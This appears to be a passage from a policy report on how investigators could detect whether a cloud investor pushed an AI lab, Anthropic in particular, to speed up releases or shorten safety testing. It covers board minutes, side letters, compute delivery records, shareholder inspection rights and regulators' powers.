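Several kinds of record would be much likelier to exist, or would look different, if a cloud investor were speeding up a lab.

| Record | What would suggest investor influence | What would suggest another cause | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board minutes | Directors discuss an investor's reaction before approving a release | They discuss competitors, customers or test results | Directors, courts and some shareholders |
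| Side letters | The investor has a right to comment on launches | Its rights cover only financial matters | Competition authorities and courts |
| Milestone definitions | A payment depends on a release, or on a target the lab might narrowly miss | The lab passed every target long before it was due | SEC staff |
| Records of compute allocation | Deliveries to the lab slip after it refuses a request, while other customers get theirs on time | Delays affect all customers alike | The cloud provider, competition authorities and courts |
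| Changes to planned release dates | Launches move forward after contact with the investor | They move forward after a competitor's launch | The lab, and outside evaluators or auditors working inside it |
| Sworn testimony | Managers say they feared the investor's reaction | They describe other reasons, and their messages agree | Courts and competition authorities |

Anthropic's listing has made its board minutes somewhat easier to obtain, because anyone can now buy a share and ask to see them. A shareholder in a Delaware company can ask to inspect its records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and can go to court if the company refuses. But the shareholder first needs some evidence of wrongdoing, and since a change in the law in 2025 the right has mostly covered formal board papers, not texts and emails. Companies also usually insist that the shareholder keep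 the papers confidential.

Compute allocation records would be the best check on whether a provider punishes a lab by delivering capacity late. A provider can easily explain one late data centre, but it would find it harder to explain why a lab's data centres were late only after arguments with the provider. To see that pattern, an investigator would need delivery dates for several customers, which no lab has. Even with those dates, two late deliveries could easily be a coincidence, because a lab might receive only four or five large blocks of capacity in a year.

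If a lab's managers cut testing because they fear how a supplier might react, they should allow more time once they have other suppliers and plenty of cash. Anthropic gained both in 2026. Someone with its internal schedules could check whether it then tested similar models for longer before release, and whether it granted safety staff's requests for extra time more often. Competition also grew that year, which would encourage shorter testing, so the comparison would be most useful if testing times changed just after a large supply deal.

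The outside evaluators that Amodei has promised to let into Anthropic might see those schedules, but their job will be to judge the company's safety. The SEC protects shareholders, competition authorities protect competition, and Illinois's auditors will check compliance. None of them is responsible for finding out whether an investor made a lab less careful. The FTC came close in 2024, when it ordered the companies to describe their partners' influence on decisions to launch products. A similar order could also require them to list every change to a planned release date or testing period, the reason staff recorded at the time, and any contact with an investor in the month before the change.
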